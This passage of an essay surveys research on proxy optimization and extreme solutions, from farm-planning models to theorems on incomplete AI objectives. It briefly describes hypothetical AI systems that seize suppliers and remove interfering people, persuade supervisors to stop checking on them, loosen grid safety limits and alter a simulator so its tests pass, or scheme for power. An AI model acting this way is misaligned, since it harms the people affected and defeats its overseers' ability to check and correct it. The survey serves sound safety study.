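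A commenter on *All I know is Goodhart*, a post by the AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong, works through a similar case. Someone's true objective is x + 2y, but y has always been 10, so they haven't noticed that it matters and maximize x alone. They start with x = 2, for a true score of 22. Raising x to 10 brings the true score to 30. But x and y draw on the same pool of 20 units, so each further unit of x reduces y by one. At x = 20 and y = 0, the true score is 20, lower than at the start. Maximizing the logarithm of x instead would lead to the same plan, because the plan with the most x also has the highest logarithm of x.

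### Farmers who grow too many crops

Agricultural economists have long worked with linear models that predict corners where real people choose mixtures. A linear farm model calculates how many acres of each crop would maximize profit within limits on land, water and other inputs. If land and water are the only scarce inputs, a corner plan has at most two crops, by the same counting argument as in the brewery example.

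Real farming regions grow many more crops. *Calibrating disaggregate economic models of agricultural production and water management* (Howitt, Medellín-Azuara and colleagues, 2012) describes a model of irrigated farming in California with 20 groups of crops. It calls the tendency to overspecialize a major problem of early optimization models.

According to Nakashima's *Positive Mathematical Programming for Farm Planning* (2011), modelers once tended to treat the gap between a model's profit and the actual profit as a measure of farmers' inefficiency, and the model's plan as something farmers should work toward. Many also added constraints, such as fixed crop rotations, until the output looked realistic. But the agricultural economist Richard Howitt pointed out in a working paper, *Positive Mathematical Programming* (1991), that a model with enough added constraints can only return what those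 constraints determine. He proposed making the costs nonlinear instead, and his 1995 journal article of the same title made the method popular.

In Howitt's example, a farmer with five acres plants three of wheat and two of oats, even though wheat is more profitable. Suppose, with invented prices, that an acre of wheat brings in $200 and costs $100 to grow, while an acre of oats leaves a profit of $70. In a linear model, the most profitable plan is five acres of wheat. Howitt infers from the farmer's choice that the third acre of wheat earns no more than an acre of oats. The method keeps the average cost of the three acres at $100, but sets the cost of an additional acre at 70 + 20x dollars, where x is the number of acres of wheat already planted. At three acres the additional cost is $130, which leaves a profit of $70, the same as for oats.

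The two models also respond differently to changes in profit. If the profit on oats rises by $10 an acre, the plan in the curved model shifts half an acre from wheat to oats. In the linear model, the plan stays the same until the rise exceeds $30, and then the whole farm switches to oats.

Howitt's method chooses the curve so that the model reproduces the farmer's three acres, so the match is no evidence for the model. Forecasts are a better test. In *How did farmers act?*, Mack, Ferjani and colleagues (2019) built models of 3,400 Swiss farms from data for 2003 to 2005 and compared their forecasts with what farmers did up to 2012. Curved costs predicted crop production better than linear costs. But in the medium and long term, the forecasts were better when the modelers kept livestock costs linear. Farmers sometimes invested in kinds of livestock they had not kept before, and a curve based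 on what a farm already does gives no information about a new activity.

The Swiss results make it hard to defend a linear model as a general guide to what a maximizer will do, but they are weaker evidence about goals. Howitt's farmers care only about expected profit and value each dollar equally. Their costs are nonlinear, because additional acres may have poorer soil or overstretch the machinery and the manager. Heckelei, Britz and Zhang (2012), in *Positive Mathematical Programming Approaches*, found that modelers had given little thought to what the nonlinear terms represent. They suggest that the terms could reflect hidden limits on labor and capital or an aversion to risk, of which only the aversion to risk would be part of the goal. A capable AI system would face the same poor soil as a farmer, but it might not run short of management time, in which case its plans would be less diverse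 than the farmer's.

The farmer plants all five acres in the curved model, as in the linear one, leaving no land for a strip of wildflowers that the neighbors might like.

### When the system doesn't know which goal is right

The argument so far assumes that the score is certain. Designers who are unsure what they want could give a system several candidate goals, each with a probability, and might expect it to compromise between them. Armstrong's *When Goodharting is optimal* (2019) examines when it would compromise. The title refers to Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good guide once people optimize for it.

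Armstrong imagines a robot on a row of three squares. Each turn it can move one square or stay put. One candidate goal gives a point for every turn on the left square, and the other for every turn on the right. The robot assigns a 50.1 percent probability to the left-hand goal and 49.9 percent to the right-hand one. To maximize its expected score, it moves to the left square and stays there forever.

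Armstrong argues that this policy is reasonable, even though it looks like the vertex picture at its worst, with a difference of 0.2 percentage points making one goal irrelevant. A person might care only about the right-hand square and know in advance only that the robot is equally likely to find either goal the more probable. If the robot commits to the more probable goal, this person expects half a point per turn. If it walks back and forth, it spends half its turns on the center square, which earns no points, so the person gets a quarter of a point per turn. They should prefer the robot to commit, though they may regret it once they know the probabilities.

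Diminishing returns change the best policy. Armstrong lets the reward for each square fall slowly, so that after the robot has spent n turns on a square, its next turn there is worth 1/(log n + 1). He also has the robot discount later rewards, so that an optimal policy exists. Under that policy, the robot visits both squares infinitely often, as long as it gives each goal a nonzero probability.

"Infinitely often" can still mean a long wait. If the robot is 99 percent sure of the left-hand goal, it has no reason to leave until the reward there has fallen to about 1/99 of its starting value. With natural logarithms, that takes more than 10⁴² turns. A patient robot with nearly equal probabilities would cross within a few turns. How much a concave goal moderates a system therefore depends heavily on how fast the returns fall.

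Armstrong thinks that part of our fear of single-minded systems comes from knowing that the things we value have diminishing returns, while the reward functions in our examples are linear. A universe with twice as much friendship and no fun would be worse than one with both. He expects that if two small changes to a world cancel out, making each a million times larger will typically leave the world much worse.

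A compromise can also have the highest expected value without diminishing returns, if the options allow gains from trade. Suppose the robot has another square worth 0.7 under the left-hand goal and 0.5 under the right-hand goal. Its expected value is about 0.60, compared with 0.501 for the left square, so the robot chooses the compromise. But if a square is worth 1.5 under the left-hand goal and −0.1 under the right-hand goal, its expected value is about 0.70, and the robot chooses it even though this harms the less likely goal.

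A reader of the post restated this in terms of the *Pareto boundary*, the set of Pareto-efficient policies. The robot needs strong beliefs to choose an extreme policy where the boundary bulges outward, but only moderate beliefs where it is straight or dented. For example, if the compromise square is worth 0.7 under the left-hand goal and 0.5 under the right-hand goal, the robot returns to the left square only if it is more than 62.5 percent sure of the left-hand goal. The probabilities act as weights, like those in the city's choice between housing and a park. The reader expected real boundaries to have parts of both shapes, which would usually keep a system from concentrating entirely on one goal.

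Armstrong attaches conditions to this. The system must weigh all the candidate goals by their probabilities instead of pursuing only the most likely one, and must account for any diminishing returns. It must also put the goals on a common scale, since otherwise a goal with a 1 percent probability counts as much as a certain one if its rewards are 100 times larger. The right goal must also be among the candidates, at a fair probability. He considers this the hardest condition to meet, because a process that favors simple goals will tend to penalize the right one. If the right goal is missing, giving the others diminishing returns doesn't help, as in the example of the town's flood defenses.

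One reader doubted that a system could infer how quickly returns diminish, and worried that in an average over many possible curves, the slowest to level off would dominate. Armstrong proposed rescaling the curves. Rohin Shah, who edited a newsletter that covered the post, noted that the analysis assumes the robot can't learn more about the true goal. If it can, committing to the most likely goal or to the average is almost always a mistake.

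Armstrong's *All I know is Goodhart* considers a system whose only information about its proxy is that it is imperfect. If errors in opposite directions are equally likely, they cancel out and the system maximizes the proxy as if it were correct. But people usually know more than that. A nail factory might use the number of straight pieces of metal as its proxy. People expect flooding the world with such pieces to be a bad way to get usable nails, and don't expect the pieces to be worth even more than the proxy suggests. A system with this information would no longer simply maximize the proxy. One commenter objected that it would just find a different policy with a high proxy score that the new information did not count against.

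### Aiming at an ordinary number

Perhaps the simplest way to get a moderate result is to give the system a moderate goal. In 2021 Armstrong considered a system that makes widgets and can choose how ambitious to be. Conventional methods produce 10 widgets, efficient ones 15 and innovative ones 30. The system could make 10,000 by dominating the world's widget industry and 10⁶⁰ by taking over the world. A system that maximizes widgets has reason to prefer the last option, but one whose goal is 15 widgets seems to have no reason to do anything unusual.

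Armstrong's reply depends on the fact that the world is uncertain. Suppose the score is −(v − 15)², where v is the number of widgets. Machines break and deliveries come late, so v varies around some mean μ. Write v − 15 as (v − μ) + (μ − 15) and square it. The cross term averages to zero, which leaves

expected score = −(variance of v) − (μ − 15)².

An efficient factory brings the second term to zero, but its output still varies. The system can keep improving its score by making the output more predictable, because the best possible variance is zero and no ordinary factory achieves that. To make the variance extremely low, it might build spare capacity, take control of its suppliers and remove any people who could interfere, even while producing an ordinary number of widgets.

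The argument also works without the square, because any smooth score with a peak at 15 curves downward there and so penalizes variation on both sides. The town's balanced budget came from the same concavity.

Yudkowsky's two-valued goal leads to a similar result. If success scores 1 and failure 0, the expected score equals the probability of success. It is therefore linear in that probability and highest at the top of the range, so a plan that succeeds with probability 0.9999 beats one with probability 0.999. A system that has already filled the cauldron might therefore build guards and sensors in case the cauldron is not actually full.

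In both cases the system would use resources that the goal did not seem to require. The town that met its targets for roads and schools had 10 units left over. If the outcomes are uncertain, the town has a reason to spend those units on becoming more likely to meet the targets, and flood defenses again get nothing.

### What certainty is worth

These arguments show which plan ranks higher, but not by how much. If the standard deviation of the widget count falls from 2 to 0.1, the variance falls from 4 to 0.01, so the gain is 3.99. Even perfect control would gain only 4, the amount the system would lose if it missed the target by two widgets every time. Raising the chance of success from 0.999 to 0.9999 gains 0.0009, and certainty would add another 0.0001.

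If the score includes a modest penalty for controlling variation, that penalty can outweigh gains of this size. For example, suppose that keeping the standard deviation at s subtracts 2/s points, so that halving it doubles the penalty.

| Standard deviation | Loss from variance | Cost of control | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 1 | 5 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 4 | 4.25 |
| 0.1 | 0.01 | 20 | 20.01 |

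The best standard deviation is 1, so the system makes its factory somewhat more reliable and then stops. A similar penalty also makes the system stop when it has the two-valued goal. If the penalty is 0.0005 for each extra nine in the probability, going from 0.999 to 0.9999 is worthwhile because it gains 0.0009. The next nine would gain only 0.00009, so the system stops at 0.9999.

Goals with a target therefore have an advantage over goals that reward more of something without limit. A penalty of a few points can deter a system from taking over the world to reduce its variance, because it could gain at most four points. A penalty of that size wouldn't deter a system that scores a point per widget and could make 10⁶⁰ of them. Armstrong's and Yudkowsky's arguments are right about which plan a system ranks first when taking control carries no penalty, but they don't show that every modest goal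 leads to a takeover.

But the cost has to be part of the score. Steel and electricity are expensive to the factory's owner, but if the score doesn't include them, the system treats them as free except where they limit its output, and it will use more of them for a gain of even 0.0009. Developers add a curved penalty of roughly this kind when they train a language model with a penalty for moving away from its base policy.

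Setting the size of the cost is also difficult. In the widget example, the best standard deviation is proportional to the cube root of the cost of control. If a more capable system could control its surroundings at a thousandth of the cost, or 0.002/s, its best standard deviation would be 0.1. A cost that keeps one system moderate may therefore be too low for its successor. The gains can also add up over time. If the factory earns its score every day for 10,000 days, reducing the standard deviation from 2 to 0.1 is worth 39,900 points, so a one-off cost of a few points would not deter the system from seizing control of the suppliers.

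A penalty on control is also a proxy, and it can fail the way the 50-kilogram limit did in Yudkowsky's cauldron story. A widget system that is penalized for every machine and guard it adds has a reason to look for kinds of control that the designers forgot to penalize, such as persuading its supervisors that they no longer need to visit.

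## The reply that the conclusion survives without linearity

The town that divided its budget 60 to 40 between roads and schools was not at a corner, but it still spent nothing on flood defenses. Defenders of the vertex picture can use cases like this to argue that strong optimization takes resources away from whatever the score leaves out, even when the optimum is not at a corner. How much of this they can prove depends on what they assume about the score and the options.

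### Three theorems and what each assumes

| Score | Options | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Continuous and monotone | Compact | Every best option is on the boundary |
| Continuous and convex | Compact and convex | Some best option is an extreme point |
| Linear | A polytope | Some best option is a vertex |

A *monotone* score always rises when any variable it mentions rises. The *boundary* of a set consists of the points in the set that have points outside it arbitrarily close to them. A *polytope* is a bounded convex shape with flat sides, in any number of dimensions.

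The boundary result holds because a continuous score reaches a highest value somewhere on any compact set, but can't reach it at an interior point. From an interior point, a variable in the score could increase slightly while the point stayed in the set, and the score would increase too.

This result covers most goals with diminishing returns, including the town's logarithmic score, but not the town's targets of 70 for roads and 20 for schools. The score for those targets falls once road spending passes 70, so it isn't monotone, and its best plan left 10 units unspent. The result is also of little use when options come in whole units. Each possible load of the van is an isolated point surrounded by infeasible points, so every load, even the empty one, is on the boundary.

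The result for convex scores is *Bauer's maximum principle*. With finitely many variables, every point of a compact convex set is a weighted average of extreme points, and its convex score is at most the same weighted average of their scores. So no point can score higher than the best of the extreme points it averages. On a polytope the extreme points are the vertices, so any convex score has an optimal vertex there, whether or not it is linear. This is why maximizing the sum of squares put all the town's money into roads.

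Only the boundary result allows for diminishing returns, and it doesn't determine which part of the boundary the best option is on. Every plan that spends the town's whole budget is on the boundary, including plans with generous flood defenses. To show that flood defenses get nothing, we need a further assumption about how they compete with roads and schools.

### A robot with an incomplete goal

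Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, state such an assumption and work out what follows from it. In their model, a person cares about L attributes of the world, such as clean air and free time, each measured so that more is better. A state of the world is a list s of L numbers. Each attribute i has a floor bᵢ, below which it can't go. Two functions complete the description:

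- U(s), the true objective, is continuous and rises whenever any attribute rises.
- C(s), the constraint, is also continuous and also rises whenever any attribute rises. A state is feasible if C(s) ≤ 0.

The person can't write down everything that matters, so they give a robot a proxy objective that includes only J of the L attributes. The proxy rises with each attribute it includes. The robot changes the world continuously, passing only through feasible states, and eventually brings the proxy arbitrarily close to its highest feasible value (or raises it forever, if there is no highest value). The model assumes nothing else about how the robot works.

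Theorem 1 is that if the state of the world settles to a limit, every omitted attribute ends at its floor. The proof uses an exchange argument. Suppose clean air is an omitted attribute and ends above its floor. Lowering it slightly would reduce C, leaving room under the constraint. Because C is continuous, the robot could use that room to raise an attribute in the proxy slightly. The new state would be feasible and have a higher proxy score, so the robot can't have finished.

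The proof doesn't use mixtures of states or require a constant rate of exchange, so the feasible set can be non-convex and the proxy can have any curvature.

The brewery example shows why the constraint has to rise in *every* attribute. The brewery has separate limits on corn, hops and malt, so giving up leftover malt would free neither corn nor hops, and the exchange used in the proof would gain nothing.

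Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell point out that reaching the floor isn't necessarily bad. Suppose a unit of roads and a unit of parks cost the same, and people value the unit of roads twice as much, however many of each there are. The best plan then has no parks. Optimizing a proxy that omits parks produces this same plan, so nobody is worse off for the omission.

### When harm is certain

By Theorem 2, an incomplete proxy is sure to do harm when the set of feasible states with true value at least u is compact for every u, however low. Compact here means that the set doesn't stretch to infinity in any direction, so pushing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or bad.

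If the condition holds, then for every level u, every incomplete proxy and every omitted attribute, full optimization drives the true value to u or lower, provided that the attribute's floor is low enough. The proof is another exchange argument. Among the feasible states worth at least u, one has the highest proxy score. If the omitted attribute, say clean air, can fall further from there, the robot can trade some of it for an attribute in the proxy and get a higher score. No state worth at least u therefore maximizes the proxy, so the robot must end in a state worth less than u.

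Conversely, the theorem shows that if the condition fails, the robot can push at least one incomplete proxy to its limit while the true value keeps returning to an acceptable level.

The condition fails when the true objective and the constraint are both linear. Suppose the proxy mentions x and omits y, and x + y ≤ 10. An attribute can be negative because we can measure it from any reference point, such as last year's level. The table compares a linear true objective with one that has diminishing returns.

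| x | y | True value if x + y | True value if −2⁻ˣ − 2⁻ʸ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 10 | −0.06 |
| 10 | 0 | 10 | −1.00 |
| 15 | −5 | 10 | −32.00 |
| 20 | −10 | 10 | −1,024.00 |

Under the linear objective, the robot can swap y for x forever without doing harm. If the person had valued x twice as much as y, every swap would have been an improvement. Under the curved objective, further units of x are soon worth almost nothing, while each unit of y lost does twice as much harm as the one before.

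Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell generalize this with a quantity they call *sensitivity*, which is the true value gained per unit of shared resources, as measured by C, when an attribute increases slightly. Proposition 1 is that the condition for certain harm holds if three things are true. First, as each attribute grows, its sensitivity never rises and tends to zero. Second, the true objective and the constraint are both sums with a separate term for each attribute. Third, increasing an attribute always takes at least some positive minimum of resources per unit.

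Diminishing returns, which critics cite as a reason to expect moderate plans, can also make an omission more harmful. They lead to a balance only among the attributes the proxy includes. As an omitted attribute runs out, diminishing returns in the true objective mean that people lose more and more and gain less and less in return. Harm isn't guaranteed in the linear case, which is where the vertex picture started.

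But the guarantee requires a low floor. A town can't have less than no flood defenses, so its loss is limited to what it would suffer without them. That could be a few flooded basements or the loss of most of the population, and the theorem doesn't determine which.

### Four attributes of a recommendation system

As an example, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell use a system that chooses which posts to show people. Its designers care about ad revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being, and the true value is the sum of the four. Users' attention is limited, so the squares of the four numbers can add up to at most 100. Ad revenue is easy to measure, engagement and diversity harder, and well-being hardest. The designers include only ad revenue and engagement in the proxy.

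Suppose no attribute can fall below zero, and the system starts with a ranking that is good for diversity and well-being but earns little. It then raises the two proxy attributes together.

| Ad revenue | Engagement | Diversity | Well-being | Proxy | True value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 7 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| 3 | 3 | 6.40 | 6.40 | 6 | 18.8 |
| 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| 7 | 7 | 1 | 1 | 14 | 16 |
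| 7.07 | 7.07 | 0 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

The true value rises at first, because the system started with too little of the things in the proxy. It peaks at 20 and is back to 16 by the time diversity and well-being have fallen to 1. Raising the proxy by the last 0.14 lowers the true value by almost 2 points.

At the end, ad revenue and engagement are equal. Under the squared constraint, each further unit of an attribute uses more attention than the last, so putting everything into ad revenue would give a lower proxy score (10 instead of 14.1). The critics are right that the attributes in the proxy end in balance, but the other two still end at zero, as in the vertex picture. All five states in the table lie on the curved surface of the feasible set, which makes them all extreme points, so being an extreme point doesn't distinguish the best state from the worst.

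The harm is modest in this case, and whether there is any depends on the starting point. If a system had begun with a poor ranking, with 3 of everything, the true value would have risen from 12.

### Protecting attributes and updating the proxy

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell propose two remedies. One is to make the robot leave the omitted attributes unchanged. Every gain in the proxy is then an equal gain in true value, provided the proxy scores the attributes it includes as the person would, given the current levels of the rest. This prevents harm, but in the example it also prevents any benefit. With diversity and well-being each fixed at 7, the squares of the other two attributes can add up to at most 2. Those attributes are already at their best levels, 1 each, so the true value stays at 16. Designers would also have to protect a long list of things they haven't managed to write down, which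 Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell expect to remain difficult.

The other remedy is to keep changing the proxy. This works only if the robot is efficient, meaning it never gives up an omitted attribute without putting the freed resources into the proxy. A wasteful robot could ruin content diversity for a negligible gain in revenue, and if the person can't rule this out, the safest choice is to switch the robot off immediately.

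With an efficient robot, the person should put the J attributes with the highest sensitivities into the proxy. Any gain in the proxy then increases true value, as long as the world stays close to its current state. In the example, an attribute at level s has a sensitivity of 1/(2s). At the start this is 0.5 for ad revenue and engagement and about 0.07 for the other two, so the designers chose the right proxy. Once the world has changed to (5, 5, 5, 5), all four sensitivities are 0.1, so the proxy has become a bad choice and the designers should stop.

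Combining the remedies works better than either alone. At each step, the person puts only the most sensitive and the least sensitive attributes into the proxy, and the robot holds everything else fixed. Starting from (1, 1, 7, 7), the robot first trades diversity for ad revenue and reaches (5, 1, 5, 7), worth 18. It then trades well-being for engagement and reaches (5, 5, 5, 5), worth 20. If the true objective is concave and the constraint is convex, this procedure always converges to the best possible state.

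However, it requires the person to know at every step which attributes matter most, even though the problem arose because they couldn't list them. The robot must also change the world slowly enough for people to keep up, and it must not interfere with the updates.

### Whether everything competes

The premise most open to doubt is that the constraint rises in every attribute, so that everything people value competes for the same resources. Economists have long studied a similar problem in employment contracts. As *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (2026) recounts, Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom established in 1991 that agents shift their effort toward measured tasks. But this research also allows for tasks that help each other. *Power and Limitations of Aggregation in Compound AI Systems* (2026) explains that two tasks are *substitutes* if effort on one makes effort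 on the other harder, and *complements* if it makes it easier.

An attribute omitted from the proxy can survive if it complements something in the proxy. Suppose a farmer maximizes the grain he sells, and his horse eats 2 tons a year but adds 5 tons to the harvest by pulling a plow. The farmer feeds the horse well, even though the horse's welfare isn't part of his goal. Then he gets a tractor that adds the same 5 tons. Feeding the horse now uses 2 tons of grain and adds nothing to the harvest.

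Whether two things are complements therefore depends on the options available. Happiness and smiles, for instance, stop being complements once a system can manufacture smiling faces. A more capable system has more ways to replace what it depends on, so plausibly fewer omitted attributes would stay safe as capability grows. But that is a prediction about technology, and Theorem 1 can't support it because the theorem assumes competition from the start. Some things people value may also be like the brewer's malt and not compete with anything a system could use.

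### Goals that mention everything

Theorem 1 would not apply to a proxy that listed every attribute. Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026) report a similar criticism in *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*. Neth (2026) finds Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's result insightful but objects that it covers only proxies that leave attributes out, whereas a simplified goal might include every attribute but weigh them wrongly.

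Cross and colleagues examine such goals, which they call *tradeoff proxies*. They assume that the set of feasible combinations of attributes is bounded. They prove that fully optimizing some tradeoff proxy is sure to bring the true value down to a given level if and only if some Pareto-efficient combination has a true value that low. (If the set doesn't include its edges, combinations on those edges count too.) Like Theorem 1, this result requires neither linearity nor convexity.

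The recommendation system shows how low that can be. The combination (10, 0, 0, 0) is Pareto efficient, because any increase in the other attributes would require less ad revenue, so some proxy that values all four attributes leads there. Its true value is only 10. A less contrived proxy might add up all four attributes but count ad revenue ten times. It would lead to about 9.85 for ad revenue and 0.99 for each of the others, with a true value of 12.8. No attribute reaches its floor, yet people are worse off than with the proxy that ignored diversity and well-being.

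Harmful tradeoffs of this kind can occur only if people dislike some of the efficient combinations. If every efficient combination is reasonably good, maximizing any proxy that includes everything also gives a reasonably good result.

Cross and colleagues also consider goals with no separate attributes. In their example, a computer controls two switches at a railroad junction, which gives four possible settings, one of which makes two trains crash. People rate the settings 0.9, 0.7, 0.4 and, for the crash, 0. A system could agree with them about the first three but rate the crash at 1, and it would then choose the crash. If its designers can verify only that three of its four ratings are right, they can't rule this out.

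The same reasoning applies to a million settings and a single wrong rating. But Cross and colleagues emphasize that they proved only that catastrophic proxies exist. They don't estimate how likely training is to produce one, and they concede that some of the proxies they construct aren't very natural.

### How much a designer would have to specify

The settings of a railroad junction don't form a shape, so a system has no boundary to reach except in the trivial sense that applies to the van. In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) also treat outcomes as separate items with no geometry, but each policy in their model leads to various outcomes with probabilities that depend on the environment. They ask how much information about people's wishes a proxy must contain to be safe.

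In their model, every outcome has a true reward between −1 and 1. The designer fixes a proxy reward before the agent learns about its environment. The agent then learns exactly how the environment works and picks the policy with the highest expected proxy reward.

Marklund and colleagues base their definition of catastrophe on two imaginary robots. One has an untrained neural network and moves its joints more or less at random, so it falls over and accomplishes nothing, good or bad. The other is superintelligent and maximizes a randomly generated reward function, so it may rearrange the world into something nobody would recognize. A result is catastrophic if its expected true reward falls below a threshold between what the two robots achieve.

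They also imagine a coding agent that maintains the software for an energy grid and is scored on the number of outages and on tests in a simulator. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so the agent loosens the safety limits that trigger them, then alters the simulator so that its code keeps passing the tests. The agent has to be quite competent to do this much damage.

Theorem 1 of their paper gives a minimum for the information that a safe proxy must contain:

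information in bits ≥ (1/p) × D(v ‖ q)

Here p measures *attainability*. A capable agent that tries to bring about a given outcome has some probability of succeeding, averaged over the possible environments, and p is the highest such average for any outcome. The threshold for catastrophe is v. The baseline q is the average true reward from maximizing the best proxy that contains no information about the designer's wishes, plus half the standard deviation of that reward. D(v ‖ q) is the KL divergence between a coin that lands heads with probability v and one that lands heads with probability q.

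If attainability is one in a million, the threshold is 0.5 and the baseline is 0.01, then

D = 0.5 × log₂(0.5/0.01) + 0.5 × log₂(0.5/0.99) ≈ 2.33 bits,

and the proxy must contain at least 2.3 million bits of information about what the designer wants.

Marklund and colleagues explain the formula with a case in which outcomes are either safe or unsafe. If only 1 percent are safe, raising the chance that a highly ranked outcome is safe from 1 percent to 50 percent takes about 2.33 bits. But the designer doesn't know which outcomes will be attainable. An agent that went down its ranking would pass about a million outcomes before finding one it could bring about, so the designer has to improve the odds for roughly a million of them.

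The minimum of 2.3 million bits is about 290 kilobytes, which is smaller than many photographs. A choice between two given outcomes conveys at most one bit, so a designer who used only such choices would need at least 2.3 million of them, which is laborious but not impossible. The minimum would be prohibitive only if attainability were much lower. At one in a trillion, it is 2.3 trillion bits. The baseline matters far less, since lowering it from 0.01 to 0.0001 only raises the minimum from 2.3 million bits to 5.6 million.

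Marklund and colleagues give much larger numbers for the coding agent. They suggest that specifying one outcome might take terabytes, since an outcome includes everything the agent will observe, and that a proxy might have to cover millions or billions of outcomes. But by their own interpretation of the formula, the relevant quantity is the information needed to pick out *some* safe outcome, which depends on how rare safe outcomes are. If one in a million is safe, 20 bits are enough, however long a full description is. One terabyte would be necessary only if about one outcome in 2^(8 trillion) were safe.

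### If similar outcomes have similar value

The bound assumes that true rewards are independent across outcomes, so learning that people would like one future reveals nothing about whether they would like another that differs by a single pixel. Nobody's preferences are like that, and training on examples would be pointless if they were. Marklund and colleagues acknowledge the limitation and address it with Theorem 2, in which outcomes fall into known groups. Outcomes in the same group have the same true reward, and rewards are independent between groups. The formula stays the same, except that p is now the highest attainability of any *group*, meaning the chance that a capable agent can reach some outcome in it.

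How much grouping outcomes lowers the minimum depends on how attainability varies within a group. Suppose each group contains 1,000 outcomes, each attainable with a probability of one in a million. If these probabilities are independent, the chance that at least one outcome in the group is attainable is about one in a thousand, and the minimum falls from 2.3 million bits to about 2,300. If the outcomes in a group are either all attainable or all unattainable, grouping them makes no difference. Marklund and colleagues rely on the second case, because similar outcomes are probably about equally attainable, and conclude that generalizing from one outcome to another is unlikely to solve the problem.

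That seems reasonable for small groups of nearly identical outcomes, but not for every way of grouping them. Because p is the highest value for any group, one easily attainable group is enough to make the lower bound small. For example, one group might contain all the futures in which the energy grid runs much as it does today. A capable agent could nearly always reach one of these, so the bound would be a few bits. A safe proxy could still be hard to write, since the theorem gives only a lower bound, but the theorem would no longer show that it is. The conclusion therefore holds only if people's preferences are so irregular that no large group of attainable futures is uniformly acceptable. The model also assumes that what people want is independent of what is attainable, although people often want things close to what they already have.

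### Some optimization can be better than none

The agent in this model maximizes exactly and knows its environment fully. Marklund and colleagues note that developers usually deploy a system with its parameters frozen, and that such a system isn't explicitly maximizing anything, though it might act as if it were. Whether trained networks maximize at all is a separate dispute, but even a system that does respond to a proxy produces quite a different result if it responds only partly.

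To model a partial response, Marklund and colleagues start from a base policy that chooses at random among the best policies available to someone who knows nothing about the environment or the true reward. The agent then maximizes λ times the expected proxy reward, minus the KL divergence from this base, where λ is the optimization pressure. At zero the agent follows the base policy, and as λ grows it approaches exact maximization. The solution multiplies each policy's base probability by e to the power of λ times its expected proxy reward, then rescales the results to sum to one.

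Suppose an agent has three policies. A helpful one has an expected proxy reward and an expected true reward of 0.6, and a mediocre one has 0.4 for both. A disastrous one has a proxy reward of 1 and a true reward of 0. The base gives the disastrous policy a probability of one in a million and divides the rest equally between the other two.

| λ | Chance of helpful policy | Chance of disastrous policy | Proxy reward | True reward |
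|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.0001% | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 10 | 88% | 0.01% | 0.58 | 0.58 |
| 20 | 98% | 0.6% | 0.60 | 0.59 |
| 30 | 75% | 25% | 0.70 | 0.45 |
| 40 | 5% | 95% | 0.98 | 0.03 |

At first, the pressure mostly moves probability from the mediocre policy to the helpful one. Later, the disastrous policy's higher proxy reward outweighs its low starting probability. The true reward rises and then falls, as it did for the recommendation system, although this example has no attributes, floors or shared resources.

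Theorem 3, which Marklund and colleagues call Goldilocks' Law, establishes the first part of this pattern in general. However few bits the designer can convey, there is a proxy within that limit and a positive λ for which the agent does better than the base policy. If policies and outcomes are finite in number, the only condition is that the policies in the base sometimes differ in true value. The proof uses a proxy that is a small fraction of the true reward plus random noise. The noise is as likely to raise the score of a good policy as a bad one, so the first slight increase in pressure improves the true reward on average.

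The theorem doesn't give the size of the improvement, which may be tiny, or a way to find the right λ. In the three-policy example, the proxy reward keeps rising from λ = 0 to λ = 40, so designers who watched only the proxy would have no reason to stop at 20. In practice, developers limit optimization by keeping a model close to its base policy or by stopping training early, but both methods also limit how useful the system can become. Marklund and colleagues therefore suggest updating the proxy as the system learns, much as Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell do.

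## The objection that trained networks do not choose by maximizing

The robot in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model stops only when no trade would raise its score, but a real system doesn't have to behave this way. A linear-program solver returns a plan with the highest possible value of one explicit score. A trained neural network turns a situation into an action through a long chain of multiplications and additions, and no step has to compare that action with an alternative. Critics who stress this difference don't expect to predict what the network will do by finding the highest-scoring plan.

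### What training reinforces

In the simplest kind of reinforcement learning, the network tries an action and the training program gives it a numerical reward. The program then adjusts the network's weights to make the action more likely if the reward was higher than usual and less likely if it was lower. The reward also sets the size of the adjustment, but the finished network need not contain any record of the reward.

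The earlier agent can follow a helpful, a mediocre or a disastrous policy, which earn rewards of 0.6, 0.4 and 1. A solver would pick the disastrous policy at once. But this kind of training can't reinforce behavior that the network never tries. If the disastrous policy starts with a probability of one in a million, the chance that it comes up at least once in 10,000 tries is about 1 percent. By then, training may have firmly established the helpful policy, even though its reward isn't the highest.

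The AI safety researcher Alex Turner developed this view in *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022). In his account, reward "chisels" patterns of thinking into a network, and the finished network doesn't mainly pursue reward. He calls a system a *reward optimizer* if it gets a lot of reward and reliably chooses reward over the task when it can have only one. A robot trained to eat pizza for reward would qualify if it took the reward and left the pizza.

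Turner had already criticized the solver-like picture in an AXRP podcast interview (2021). In that picture, designers give an AI a rule, and the AI surveys the outcomes it could bring about and works out which is best. He called this picture an "unnatural or improper frame" for producing the properties people want from a powerful system.

Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, dispute a related argument. Some writers expect training to produce schemers, systems that deceive people while planning to gain power. One of their reasons is that a schemer could have almost any goal, while a non-schemer must have a benign one. Belrose and Pope reply that the number of possible goals is no evidence about which ones training will produce. Similar reasoning would wrongly predict that large networks memorize their training examples instead of generalizing, because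 far more settings of the weights memorize than generalize. The same objection applies to Yudkowsky's hypothesis that *most* goals have their maximum at a weird extreme. The hypothesis is informative about trained systems only if training produces goals in roughly the same proportions as they occur among all the goals that could be written down.

A well-known video game experiment supports Turner's account. The training program rewarded an agent for collecting a coin that was always at the right-hand end of the level, and the agent learned to run right rather than to look for the coin. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) cites this as a case of right outputs for the wrong reasons. The result should also worry anyone reassured by Turner's account, because a habit of running right, with no comparison of options, still takes the agent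 to the right-hand wall, which is as extreme a position as the level contains.

### Systems that do compare options

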